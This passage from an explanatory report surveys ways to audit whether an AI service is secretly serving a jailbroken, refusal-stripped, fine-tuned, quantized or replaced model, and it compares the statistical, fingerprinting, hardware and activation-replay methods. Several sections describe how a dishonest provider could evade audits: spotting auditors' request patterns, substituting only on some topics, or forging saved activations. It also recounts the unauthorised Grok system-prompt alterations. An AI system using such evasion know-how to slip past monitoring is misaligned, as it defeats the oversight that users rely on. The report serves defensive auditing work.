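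An audit that asks only about recipes and spreadsheets would miss even a jailbreak prompt with obvious effects on the output if the provider added it only to questions about weapons. Similarly, an audit run at night, when traffic is light, would miss a quantized copy that the provider serves only when traffic is heavy.

If only some of the audit's prompts are on the affected topic, their share takes the place of q. Suppose a provider replaces the model on all medical questions, 2% of the auditor's prompts are medical, and 20 prompts would be enough at full substitution. A general audit would then need 20 ÷ 0.02², or 50,000 prompts, while an audit of only medical questions would need 20.

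An auditor who doesn't know the topic can test each subject separately. With 25 subjects, each test has to be stricter to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, which raises the number of prompts per subject from 20 to about 60. The total is about 1,500 prompts instead of 50,000. This works only if one of the subjects closely matches the provider's rule. A rule that depends on a particular phrase, the customer's account or the length of the conversation could still go undetected.

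Keeping the audit inconspicuous helps with a different problem, a provider who tries to recognise auditors and send them to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested whether RUT goes unnoticed, and their experiments didn't include a provider who knew about the audit. They call the question a priority for future work and mention in particular a provider who looks for patterns across many prompts.

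Such a provider could compare incoming requests with the audit questions, which come from a public collection. It could also look for a hundred unrelated questions from one account, all with a 30-token answer limit and no follow-up, which is what an audit run exactly as in the paper would send. An auditor could spread the calls over several accounts, allow longer answers and cut them locally, but these precautions are untested too.

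A customer can avoid part of the problem by auditing with their own requests. Gao and colleagues designed their test so that users can check an endpoint on the task they care about. If the prompts are a random sample of the customer's real traffic, a rule that switches models by topic affects the audit as often as the customer's work. The audit can still miss a rare substitution, but the provider can no longer hide a frequent one by switching only on topics the auditor left out.

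## What have audits of live services found, and can they tell a substitute from an honest setting?

Audits of commercial endpoints have found many whose output differs from the reference model's or changes without notice. The audits have rarely established why, and none described here traced a difference to a hidden jailbreak prompt or fine-tuning. Honest providers also change a model's output when they choose a temperature, penalties and a default system prompt. Auditors can design a test to allow for these settings, but it may then miss a mild jailbreak prompt.

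| Audit | Period | Endpoints | Result | Causes identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, MMD | Summer 2024 | 31 | 11 differed from Meta's weights | None |
| Zhu and colleagues, RUT and MMD | Published in 2025 | 4 | RUT flagged 2, MMD flagged 3 | A missing space, in one case |
| Chauvin and colleagues, log-probabilities | Over four months in 2025 | 189 | 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints | Probably a tokenizer change, in one case |
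| Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, B3IT | 23 days, including late January 2026 | 53 | Lasting changes on 8 | An announced change of model, in one case |

### Comparisons with a trusted copy

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested nine companies that sold access to four Llama models. Those models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of what the same companies serve today. The researchers tested ten batches of answers from each endpoint, accepting either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as the reference. They rejected a batch only if it differed from both references at a significance level of 1%, and failed an endpoint if they rejected at least half its batches.

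All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. The result could depend on the prompts, as Amazon's Llama 3 8B passed on Wikipedia passages and programming tasks but failed on chat requests.

Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the genuine model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but the published samples suggest a changed setting more than a different model. When asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, Perplexity's endpoint gave the same publisher and year in all three answers, while the reference model's answers varied. Gao and colleagues concluded that the endpoint's output was less varied than it should have been. The genuine weights would also produce less varied output at a temperature below the requested 1, although other changes could have the same effect.

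The passes are also hard to interpret. Together.ai disclosed that it used quantization, yet all four of its endpoints passed. Either those endpoints ran at full precision or the test missed the difference. (One of the researchers co-founded Together.ai. The paper declares this and states that no audited company saw the results before publication.)

Zhu and colleagues compared three small models served by Nebius, Novita and Hugging Face with copies they ran on their own processor. The table gives the share of repeated audits in which each test rejected the hypothesis that the served model and the copy matched.

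| Model and provider | RUT | MMD | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Nebius | 96% | 94% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Novita | 99% | 100% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B, Hugging Face | 19% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Nebius | 31% | 43% | 1% |

The Mistral result shows that a trivial difference can skew a test. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each answer, and MMD is highly sensitive to this kind of misalignment. When the researchers restored the space, MMD's rejection rate fell from 100% to 21%.

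An endpoint counted as different if a test rejected it more than half the time, so Gemma on Nebius passed. But RUT rejected it in 31% of audits, compared with 6% for the genuine model on another type of graphics processor, so the endpoint probably differed from the genuine model in some small way.

RUT and MMD both detected a difference at the two Llama endpoints, but neither test shows what differed. In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues found that RUT also detects a changed temperature or top-p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens. They consider this useful because a customer who asks for a particular temperature should get it. However, a quantized copy and a mishandled temperature setting can therefore produce the same test result.

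### Changes over time

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to follow 189 endpoints at ten providers, sending each the letter "x" every hour. They compared each set of 24 readings with the next 24 and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. This strict rule probably excluded many small changes.

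The 37 suspected changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. Chutes had 11, Fireworks 9, Nebius 7 and Lambda 6, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because the published weights are fixed. Two of the changes on free endpoints also appeared on the paid versions, so there may be slightly fewer separate events.

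The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one case on Chutes, the text of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

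Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored 53 live endpoints with B3IT, which uses prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost tied. They took these endpoints from a previous list and checked them once a day for 23 days. They only searched the 131 endpoints mentioned earlier for suitable prompts. They counted a change only if an endpoint behaved one way for at least four days and then another way for at least four days.

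Eight endpoints met this condition. That works out to about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate from log-probability tracking, but the studies covered different endpoints and months and used different rules. One of the eight changes has a known cause. According to Together.ai's public changelog, the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B, a newer and larger model, on January 29, 2026. B3IT detected this full replacement, which confirms that the method works, but the company had announced the change, so it isn't an example of deception.

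Two more changes affected DeepSeek V3 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. They may be related to a similar redirection that Together.ai announced on January 23, but Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues couldn't confirm this.

### Why no audit has confirmed a jailbreak or a fine-tune

The causes identified so far are a missing space, a probable tokenizer change and an announced redirection. This doesn't mean jailbroken or fine-tuned substitutes are rare, because an equality test can't show why an endpoint failed. Most providers had no obligation to explain, and those that answered gave no details.

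Evidence of outright misrepresentation is stronger for unofficial resellers, often called shadow APIs. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang et al., 2026) cites a measurement study from the same year, *Real Money, Fake Models*, which found deceptive claims about models "at a meaningful scale". These claims are about which model answers, so they are evidence that resellers replace the model entirely, not that they jailbreak it.

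Ordinary faults can also resemble deliberate substitution. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues describe bugs in Anthropic's serving software that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. At the worst point, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. To an auditor who saw only text, this would have looked much like a provider sending those requests to a weaker model.

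### The three Grok incidents

The closest documented case to a hidden jailbreak prompt involves a developer's own product. Three times in 2025, people on the social network X used a version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, whose system prompt had been altered. Chauvin and colleagues recount that in posts, xAI and Igor Babuschkin, then at the company, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees. Grok's own account posted that a bad update caused the third.

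In these incidents, as with a hidden jailbreak prompt, someone changed instructions that users couldn't see. They also show that the company named on the product may not have approved the change. But an altered prompt isn't necessarily a jailbreak, and xAI was serving its own model, so no reseller could be responsible. Chauvin and colleagues cite the incidents as a reason to monitor services, but don't credit any statistical audit with discovering them.

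Monitoring xAI's API might not have revealed the altered prompts. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 14 xAI endpoints and found one change, on Grok 4, but the altered prompts were in the version of Grok on X. Developers who call a model through an API usually supply their own system prompt, so a change to the chatbot's prompt needn't affect the API. An auditor would have had to question the chatbot on X and compare its answers with earlier ones. Kröger and Barkett's results with Grok 4 suggest this could work, although an auditor waiting for an unknown change wouldn't know which subject to ask about.

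### How much honest settings change the output

Even in the toy model, ordinary settings can change the probabilities almost as much as a jailbreak prompt does. One such setting is a presence penalty, which discourages repetition by subtracting a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared. The table starts from the usual logits of 2, 1 and 0 and assumes, for the penalty, that "Sorry" has already appeared.

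| Setting | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Well" | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, temperature 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.16 nats |
| Presence penalty of 1.5 | 0.307 | 0.506 | 0.186 | 0.27 nats |
| Jailbreak prompt that swaps "Sorry" and "Sure" | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.42 nats |

Like the jailbreak prompt, the penalty makes "Sure" the most likely token. An auditor who measured only the size of the difference would have trouble telling which change was harmless.

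Real providers vary this much too. *API-TAIL* examined OpenRouter endpoints for two recent open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Of the 36 endpoints that completed a short check, 8 used 4-bit weights, 6 ignored the requested temperature and 2 documented adding their own system prompt. Some did more than one of these, and 26 did none as far as the researchers could tell. Even an endpoint that looks standard may apply a presence penalty. In an earlier study, the same researchers found a penalty of about 1.5 on a model developer's own endpoint.

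Using a single reference distribution therefore causes false alarms, and raising the cut-off to avoid them weakens the test. Suppose an auditor asks for a temperature of 1, but an honest endpoint serving the toy model uses 0.5. With 200 one-token answers, RUT's statistic would average about 3, above its usual cut-off of 0.46, so the auditor would need a cut-off above 3 to accept this endpoint. When the toy substitute answers 10% of requests, the statistic is only about 0.28. The substitute would have to answer about half of them for the statistic to reach 3.

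### Aligning the temperature first

*API-TAIL* distinguishes a shift in all the answers from a few strange ones. The rationale is that honest settings mostly make the whole batch more or less surprising, while a substitute that handles a fraction of requests produces individual answers that are odd at any temperature.

The auditor first runs each returned answer through a local copy of the claimed model. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. For a temperature T, each answer gets the score

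z(T) = (sum of the surprisals − sum of their expected values) / √(sum of their variances)

where the copy supplies the expected values and variances at each position. An answer that is exactly as surprising as the model's own answers usually are scores 0.

In the toy model at temperature 1, the surprisals of "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well" are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41. Their expected value is 0.83 and their standard deviation is 0.65. A one-token answer of "Well" therefore scores (2.41 − 0.83)/0.65, or about 2.4. If the probabilities stayed the same at every position, four "Well" tokens in a row would score 4.8.

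The rest of the audit has three steps:

1. Try every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01, and choose the one at which the scores of all the answers add up to as near zero as possible.
2. At that temperature, count the answers that score above 3.
3. Flag the endpoint if the count is higher than a threshold set in advance.

If an honest provider uses a different temperature from the one requested, the first step estimates the actual temperature and the scores return to normal. A small number of substituted answers changes that estimate only slightly. In the short-answer tests on Qwen, substituting 10% of answers raised it from about 0.50 to 0.57, so the strangest answers still stood out.

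To set the threshold, the auditor generates answers with the local copy under 16 to 19 honest configurations. These include different temperatures and sampling limits, several penalties, a default system prompt and weights at lower precision. For each configuration, the auditor simulates 2,000 audits and finds the count of unusual answers that only 5% of them exceed. The highest count becomes the threshold, which was between 5 and 8 out of 200 answers in the experiments.

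### What the aligned test detected

*API-TAIL* tested the method with short answers of up to 30 tokens and with answers of up to 400 tokens under each provider's default settings. The method flagged each of the 26 standard endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. Counting those flags as false alarms assumes that all 26 endpoints were honest, and the evidence for that is their documentation and the short check. If one of them was serving a substitute, the audits it passed were misses.

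The researchers simulated dishonest providers by mixing real answers from other models into answers from the claimed one. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length, and the median was 0.99. Under the same calibration, RUT and MMD had no power in the main short-answer settings. MMD also had no power against two Qwen substitutes in a separate check with ten answers per prompt, even at 25% substitution.

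This comparison gives the new method an advantage, because it corrects for temperature and the older tests don't. An auditor could fit a temperature before running RUT, but the experiments didn't test this. Without the correction, the new method's own power fell to zero in three of the four combinations of claimed model and answer length.

All three weak results involved Qwen3.6-27B, the release before the claimed model. On short answers, power was 0.33 when one provider served this substitute and 0.42 when the developer's own platform did. On long answers, it was 0.69 for the provider and zero for the developer's platform, where more requests didn't help. The researchers don't explain this gap, but it suggests that serving settings can hide a substitute.

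Including penalties among the honest configurations also lowered the share of short-answer audits that wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint, from 27% to 3.5%.

### A relay audit based on simple choices

Miao and colleagues developed a test for relays that doesn't need a local copy of the model, so it also works for closed models. The auditor sends five simple prompts 50 times each, for a total of 250 requests. Each prompt asks the model to pick from a short list of items such as letters, numbers or colours. Language models tend to pick some items more often than others, and these preferences differ from model to model. The auditor then compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source.

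For each question, a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of choices have the same proportions. Suppose the trusted model picks blue 700 times out of 1,000, but the relay picks it 25 times out of 50. If both chose blue at the same rate, the combined data would predict about 34.5 blue choices from the relay. The difference gives a p-value of 0.0028.

The test then combines the five p-values, p₁ to p₅, by averaging

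tan(π × (0.5 − pᵢ))

and converting the average back into a single p-value. A p-value of 0.5 contributes nothing to the average, while a very small one contributes a large number. If the other four questions in the example all had p-values of 0.5, the combined p-value would be 0.014. The auditor would still reject equality at the 5% level, although only one question revealed a difference.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in all 240 pairings of a claimed model with a different served one, running 1,000 audits per pairing. Even in the hardest pairing, where Tencent's Hy3 answered in place of GLM-5.3, the average p-value was about 0.005. For four claimed models they examined more closely, the test made the correct decision more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents.

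These were controlled tests in which the researchers knew which model was answering. A real relay could detect that one customer had asked for a random colour 50 times and send those requests to the genuine model. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work.

They also ran the claimed model under different settings, which shows how the test responds to honest variation. They tried up to 26 configurations on four models, with 100 audits for each combination.

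| Kind of change | Examples | How often the genuine model still passed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A neutral system prompt, a temperature of 0.9 instead of 1.0, a shorter answer limit | At least 69% for Claude Sonnet 5.5; some changes led to frequent rejections for the other three |
| Moderate | Instructions to answer directly, in lower case or in JSON format | 0–1% for DeepSeek Flash; varied for Claude and GLM-5.3 |
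| Large | A neutral persona, a long irrelevant context, a temperature near zero | 0% for GPT-6 Sol; 0–6% for GLM-5.3; 0% for Claude and DeepSeek under most changes, but 100% under some |

Some of the large changes, such as telling the model to always choose the first option, are unlikely in normal use. But neutral system prompts are common, and a relay that added one could fail an audit while serving the model it advertised. A customer might mistake the failure for evidence of fraud.

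The method can also estimate which substitute a relay is using by finding the candidate model whose stored choices best match the relay's. In simulations, it identified the right model 98% of the time with five answers per question. However, it only compares the relay with models already on file. A jailbroken or fine-tuned version of the claimed model normally wouldn't be among them, so the method could misidentify it as an unrelated model.

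### Could a tolerant test miss a hidden jailbreak?

Neither *API-TAIL* nor Miao and colleagues used jailbroken or fine-tuned models as substitutes, so what follows is inference. A test trained to accept default system prompts may also accept a mild hidden jailbreak prompt, because a short jailbreak prompt may change everyday answers no more than a customer-service instruction does.

This becomes more likely as the list of honest configurations grows, because *API-TAIL* sets its threshold at the highest count that any configuration requires. Adding a configuration can therefore raise the threshold but never lower it. The temperature correction may have a similar effect, because it removes shifts that affect the whole batch, and a jailbreak prompt added to every request could cause such a shift.

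Whether an audit flags a quantized model can depend on which configurations the auditor accepts as honest. Earlier audits treated a 4-bit copy as a substitute, but the honest configurations here include a 4-bit version of Qwen. The test flagged the three Qwen endpoints with 4-bit weights in at most 0.3% of audits.

The test can still flag an endpoint that adds its own system prompt. It flagged one Qwen endpoint, which documents that it does this, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The honest configurations included only one default prompt, and accepting that prompt didn't lead the test to accept the Qwen endpoint's. The test would probably flag a theatrical jailbreak such as Evil-Bot at least as often. It flagged a Gemma endpoint with its own prompt less often, in 0.4% of audits with short answers and 52.5% with long ones, but that endpoint also used 4-bit weights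 and ignored the requested temperature.

An auditor who considers the documented Qwen prompt legitimate would have to add it to the list, which might raise the threshold a lot. The relay audit is stricter and would probably reject many hidden jailbreak prompts, but it also rejects harmless ones, and its result doesn't show which kind the provider added.

Questions that the claimed model normally refuses could help separate a substitute from an honest setting. An auditor could run the local copy under each honest configuration, count how many of these questions it answers, and set the threshold at the highest count. Temperature and penalties probably change refusals much less than they change wording, so the threshold could stay low even with a long list of configurations. No published audit appears to have set a refusal threshold this way.

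## Do identity checks or hardware proofs detect what text tests miss?

Identity checks mostly miss these changes too, because they recognise a model's family, and jailbroken, refusal-free and fine-tuned copies usually keep that family's output patterns. Hardware proofs could expose any change to the weights, but the provider has to install them. They could also expose a hidden prompt if they cover the code that assembles the prompt. A third approach, rerunning part of the provider's computation, has detected hidden prompts and quantized copies in experiments, but there is much less evidence on whether it detects fine-tuned weights.

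### What a fingerprint recognises

A model's fingerprint is a set of recurring patterns in its output. An auditor collects answers from known models and looks for the model whose answers best match the endpoint's. This works well for detecting full replacement, because models from different developers tend to produce different patterns.

Developers also use fingerprints to prove that somebody has copied their model. For example, they can train the model to give an unusual reply to a secret phrase. Such fingerprints are meant to survive fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned substitute would still pass a check that looks for them.

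The simplest identity check is to ask "Who are you?", since many models learn their name and developer in training. Cai and colleagues asked four models and their 8-bit copies such questions 500 times each. At most, the models gave their family and developer. When asked directly about their size or precision, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time.

A hidden prompt can also change a model's answer about its identity. When Cai and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Llama, the check became much less accurate for all three, although some answers contradicted the instruction. An identity check might reveal a jailbreak prompt if the model gave its name as Dan, but the provider could add an instruction to use the normal name. Refusal removal and fine-tuning on unrelated examples would probably leave the name unchanged.

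### Classifiers and exams

A text classifier learns to recognise a model from examples of its writing. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its 8-bit copy, using 10,000 training answers from each. Across four models, two 8-bit formats and four kinds of classifier, the 32 accuracies ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing. In earlier work they cite, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at distinguishing different models and about 80% accurate at distinguishing larger and smaller models of one series.

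The copies may still be detectable despite this failure. Gao and colleagues' MMD test always detected 8-bit copies of two 70-billion-parameter Llamas, though at a higher temperature and with different prompts. MMD uses many answers together, whereas a classifier judges them one at a time.

Cai and colleagues list fine-tuned variants as possible substitutes, but their classifier experiments covered only quantized copies. A classifier could probably learn to recognise a jailbreak that has the model play a theatrical character, because the character's voice is so distinctive, but the auditor would need examples of that character to train it on.

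Exams were no better at detecting quantization. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, five models differed from their 8-bit copies by less than half a point. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored 33.2%, above the original's 29.6%. An exam can still detect a much weaker replacement. Llama 3 8B scored 62.8% on MMLU, while Llama 3 70B scored 78.2%. But an exam would usually miss refusal removal, which barely lowered MMLU scores in the experiment described earlier.

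Cai and colleagues add that a provider can keep its temperature secret and blame a low score on that.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Like the relay audit described earlier, *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) relied on models' preferences among simple choices. Bruckner fingerprinted 165 models on OpenRouter by asking each for one-word answers, such as a random number, colour or city, in ten tasks and four languages. Most models answered each question 30 times, and the survey cost about $34. Asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often.

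Bruckner compared the answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. The toy model's swap of "Sorry" and "Sure" would give 0.145. The table shows averages over all the questions.

| Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the same model's answers | 0.140 (median) |
| The same model at two providers | 0.227 (median) |
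| Cogito v2.1 and the three nearest DeepSeek models | 0.268–0.308 |
| Two different models | 0.463 (median) |

At the cut-off where both error rates were equal, the method rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of different ones. It assigned models to the right family 59.5% of the time, versus 18.4% by chance.

Cogito v2.1 is the most relevant case for fine-tuning because its developer trained it from a DeepSeek V3 base. Its pairings with those three DeepSeek models were among the closest 5% of different-model pairs. The equal-error cut-off accepts slightly more than the closest 7% as the same model, so Cogito would probably pass as any of the three. A copy with only a few steps of fine-tuning should be even closer to its original.

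Heavy training can also make a model's answers stop resembling those of the family it came from. NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 49B is derived from Llama 3.3, but its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. An auditor checking for Llama would therefore reject it, but might wrongly conclude that the provider was serving Qwen.

Bruckner left refusal rates out of the fingerprint so that changes to safety filters wouldn't affect it. This makes sense for identifying a model, but it discards the best evidence of a jailbreak or refusal removal.

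### Fingerprints from obscure facts

*KBF* uses questions about numerical facts at the edge of the claimed model's knowledge. A model often repeats the same answer to these, even a wrong one, while other models give different figures. In tests on four models, each repeated its own recorded answers 84–93% of the time, while the other models matched them 44–79% of the time.

The auditor counts how many of the endpoint's answers differ from the recorded ones. If the claimed model's own answers differ from the recorded ones up to 15% of the time, 22 mismatches in 100 questions are enough to reject the endpoint at the 5% level.

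Across 16 commercial endpoints, *KBF* detected all 155 substitutions by models that were cheaper or in the same price range, and wrongly flagged none of the 16 genuine models. In simulations of partial substitution, it detected the substitute 95% of the time even when the substitute answered only 15% of requests. Cai and colleagues found that MMD's detection rate fell to about its false-alarm rate when 8-bit copies of two large Llamas answered 20% of requests. These results don't show which method is better, because an 8-bit copy is a much smaller change than a different model.

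By design, *KBF* keeps only questions whose answers stay the same when the prompt or settings change, and it treats different system prompts as honest variation. It would therefore probably miss a hidden jailbreak prompt unless the prompt also changed the model's answers to factual questions. Refusal removal and light fine-tuning might also leave most of those answers unchanged. The 155 substitutions all swapped one commercial model for another, so they don't show whether *KBF* would detect any of these changes.

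If providers returned log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary, an auditor could fingerprint the model's final layer. Llama 3.1 8B computes 128,256 logits from 4,096 activations, so its logits always lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace. Cai and colleagues suggest that monitoring this subspace could reveal fine-tuning or a hidden prompt. This seems doubtful for a hidden prompt, because the prompt changes the logits but not the matrix that determines the subspace. Cai and colleagues also know of no major provider that returns this much data.

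### Hardware attestation

The sealed hardware described earlier can issue a signed record of what the server loaded, which is called attestation. The record relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Changing a single weight produces a different hash. In the design that Cai and colleagues describe, the process works as follows:

1. The processor starts a sealed virtual machine and measures the core of the operating system as it loads.
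2. A program in that core checks the rest of the disk, including the software that runs the model.
3. That software checks the hash of the model's weights.
4. The sealed machine creates an encryption key that identifies it, and the processor signs a report of its measurements.
5. The customer checks the report and opens an encrypted connection to the sealed machine.

The graphics processor needs similar protection, which NVIDIA offers on its Hopper and Blackwell chips. Anyone can compute the correct hash for an open-weight model. With a closed model, customers can check only that the hash for a given model name stays the same, so they wouldn't notice if the provider had altered the model from the start.

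Refusal removal and full fine-tuning change the weight file, so checking its hash would reveal them however little they affect the text. But a provider can leave that file unchanged and load a LoRA from a separate file, or have the serving software quantize the model as it loads. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) made 4-bit versions of two models just by changing a start-up setting. The attestation therefore also has to cover added files and settings.

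Whether attestation exposes a hidden jailbreak prompt depends on where the provider adds it. If the customer's encrypted connection ends inside the sealed machine, the prompt has to come from the software or settings inside. Attestation exposes it there only if it covers those parts and somebody has inspected them. If the connection ends at an ordinary server or relay, that machine can add the prompt before passing the request to the model server. The model server's attestation report would still be correct, but it would not reveal the added text.

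Cai and colleagues measured what this protection costs by running Llama 3 8B on one H100 processor:

| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Unprotected | Protected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

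The last row matters most to a busy provider because it charges by the token. These figures measure speed for one small model on one processor and don't test detection. The argument that attestation would expose an altered model is based on how hashes work, and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Mathematical proofs

A cryptographic proof can show, without special hardware, that a provider ran a calculation correctly, but proving every step is very slow. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that a system called zkLLM needs about 30 minutes of computing per token for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about six weeks.

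*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of the model's layers. Its hashes cover the main weight matrices and some scaling data. A separate registry has to record the rest, including the tokenizer and the rules for choosing tokens, so a valid proof means little if that record is incomplete. *TensorCommitments* (2026) considers attacks that include malicious fine-tuning and altered system prompts.

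### Checking saved activations

A method that takes less computation is for the provider to save a little data while generating an answer, so that somebody with the same weights can check the answer later. Ong and colleagues have the provider save the 128 largest activations from the last layer once every 32 tokens, compressed to 258 bytes. The verifier runs the user's prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and compares the activations. Checking is faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the tokens at once.

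Rounding differs between processors, so the values don't match exactly. The main check therefore compares only the rough size of each value (its floating-point exponent) and allows up to 38 mismatches out of 128. The table shows the worst result from an honest run and the mildest result for each kind of change.

| What changed | Mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the hardware or the attention software | at most 28 |
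| Hidden prompt: always praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Hidden prompt: avoid the subjects of homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| Hidden prompt: advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

The method produced no false positives or false negatives in these tests. The three-word taco prompt would be hard to detect from the text of an answer about spreadsheets that never mentions food. But the extra words change the activations even when the returned text stays the same. A hidden jailbreak prompt should therefore be detectable too, although Ong and colleagues didn't test one.

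They didn't test fine-tuned weights either, and they warn that slight fine-tuning and minor changes to a prompt are much harder to detect. In preliminary experiments, the method could distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit calculation, but only by a small margin.

### How a provider could forge the evidence

The provider supplies the saved activations, so it can fake them. As Karvonen and colleagues explain, it can produce an answer by any method, run the claimed model over the user's prompt and that answer, and submit the resulting activations, which will match the verifier's. The check therefore shows that the claimed model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it.

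A provider who serves a quantized copy to save money would normally have little reason to forge the evidence, because running the full model as well would cancel the saving. But saving money isn't the motive for serving a jailbroken, refusal-free or fine-tuned copy. Such a provider would need only one extra pass over each answer, and Karvonen and colleagues note that models often process finished text three to five times faster than they generate it. The perfect results on hidden prompts therefore apply only to a provider who doesn't forge the evidence.

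### Replaying the random choices

Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by checking how the model chose each token. Many serving programs add a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to every logit and pick the token with the highest total. A number called a seed determines the random numbers, so a verifier with the same seed can repeat the choice.

Suppose the toy model runs at temperature 1 and the random numbers for "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well" are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Adding them to the logits of 2, 1 and 0 gives 2.1, 1.6 and 0.9, so the claimed model must answer "Sorry". A hidden jailbreak prompt that swaps the first two logits changes the sums to 1.1, 2.6 and 0.9, so the endpoint answers "Sure". The verifier uses the claimed model's sums to record a gap of 0.5 between "Sorry" (2.1) and "Sure" (1.6), and averages such gaps over many tokens. Honest providers and verifiers picked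 the same token more than 98% of the time.

The table gives the ROC AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models they tested.

| Change | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit storage of earlier calculations (the KV cache) | 0.832 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

Karvonen and colleagues say that a few thousand tokens are also enough to detect 8-bit weights, which RUT usually missed. A related method that compares compressed activations detected 4-bit weights from two tokens, but a provider could forge that evidence as before.

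The experiments didn't include jailbroken, refusal-free or fine-tuned models. In principle, replaying the token choices should work well against a jailbreak, because the endpoint would have to return almost exactly the tokens that the claimed model would have chosen. Running the claimed model over a finished jailbroken answer wouldn't help the endpoint pass. Detecting a careful refusal edit or a light fine-tune might require thousands of tokens on harmless questions, but if the endpoint answers a question that the claimed model would have refused, the mismatch with the claimed model's choices should be large immediately.

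The method could also help detect a provider that substitutes another model only on certain topics. A customer who keeps the seeds can check any past answer, including one on a subject they would not have thought to audit. This requires open weights and a provider that accepts seeds and discloses how it samples. Requests at temperature zero don't need a seed, but a dishonest provider could serve the genuine model for those requests and the substitute for others.

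In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried the temperature-zero version on five providers of Llama 3.1 8B, checking about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to full precision, and Silicon Flow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. This suggests that hidden text affects the score regardless of the text's purpose.

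### Which method detects which substitute

In the table, "measured" means that researchers tested the method on that kind of substitute, and "inferred" means that the result is predicted from how the method works or from related results. Researchers have tried only the text tests on actual jailbreak prompts.

| Method | Hidden jailbreak prompt | Refusal removal | Supervised fine-tuning | Quantized copy | Full replacement |
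|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUT and MMD, everyday questions | Measured: detect theatrical prompts | Inferred: detect crude edits | Measured: detect after enough training | Measured: often detect 4-bit, often miss 8-bit | Measured: detect, less reliably within a family |
| Questions the claimed model refuses | Inferred: detect | Inferred: detect | Inferred: detect if refusals are lost | Untested | Untested |
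| Identity questions | Inferred: usually miss | Inferred: miss | Inferred: usually miss | Measured: miss | Measured: detect another family, unless a prompt hides it |
| Text classifier | Untested | Untested | Untested | Measured: misses 8-bit | Measured: detects |
| Exam scores | Inferred: often miss | Inferred: usually miss | Untested | Measured: mostly miss 8-bit | Measured: detect a much weaker model |
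| One-word answers | Untested | Untested | Inferred: miss light training | Untested | Measured: 7.3% error rate |
| Obscure facts | Inferred: miss | Inferred: usually miss | Untested | Untested | Measured: detect |
| Hardware attestation | Inferred: detects if it covers the prompt code | Inferred: detects | Inferred: detects if it covers added files | Inferred: detects if it covers settings | Inferred: detects |
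| Saved activations | Measured on ordinary hidden prompts: detect unless forged | Untested | Untested | Measured: detect 4-bit | Measured: detect |
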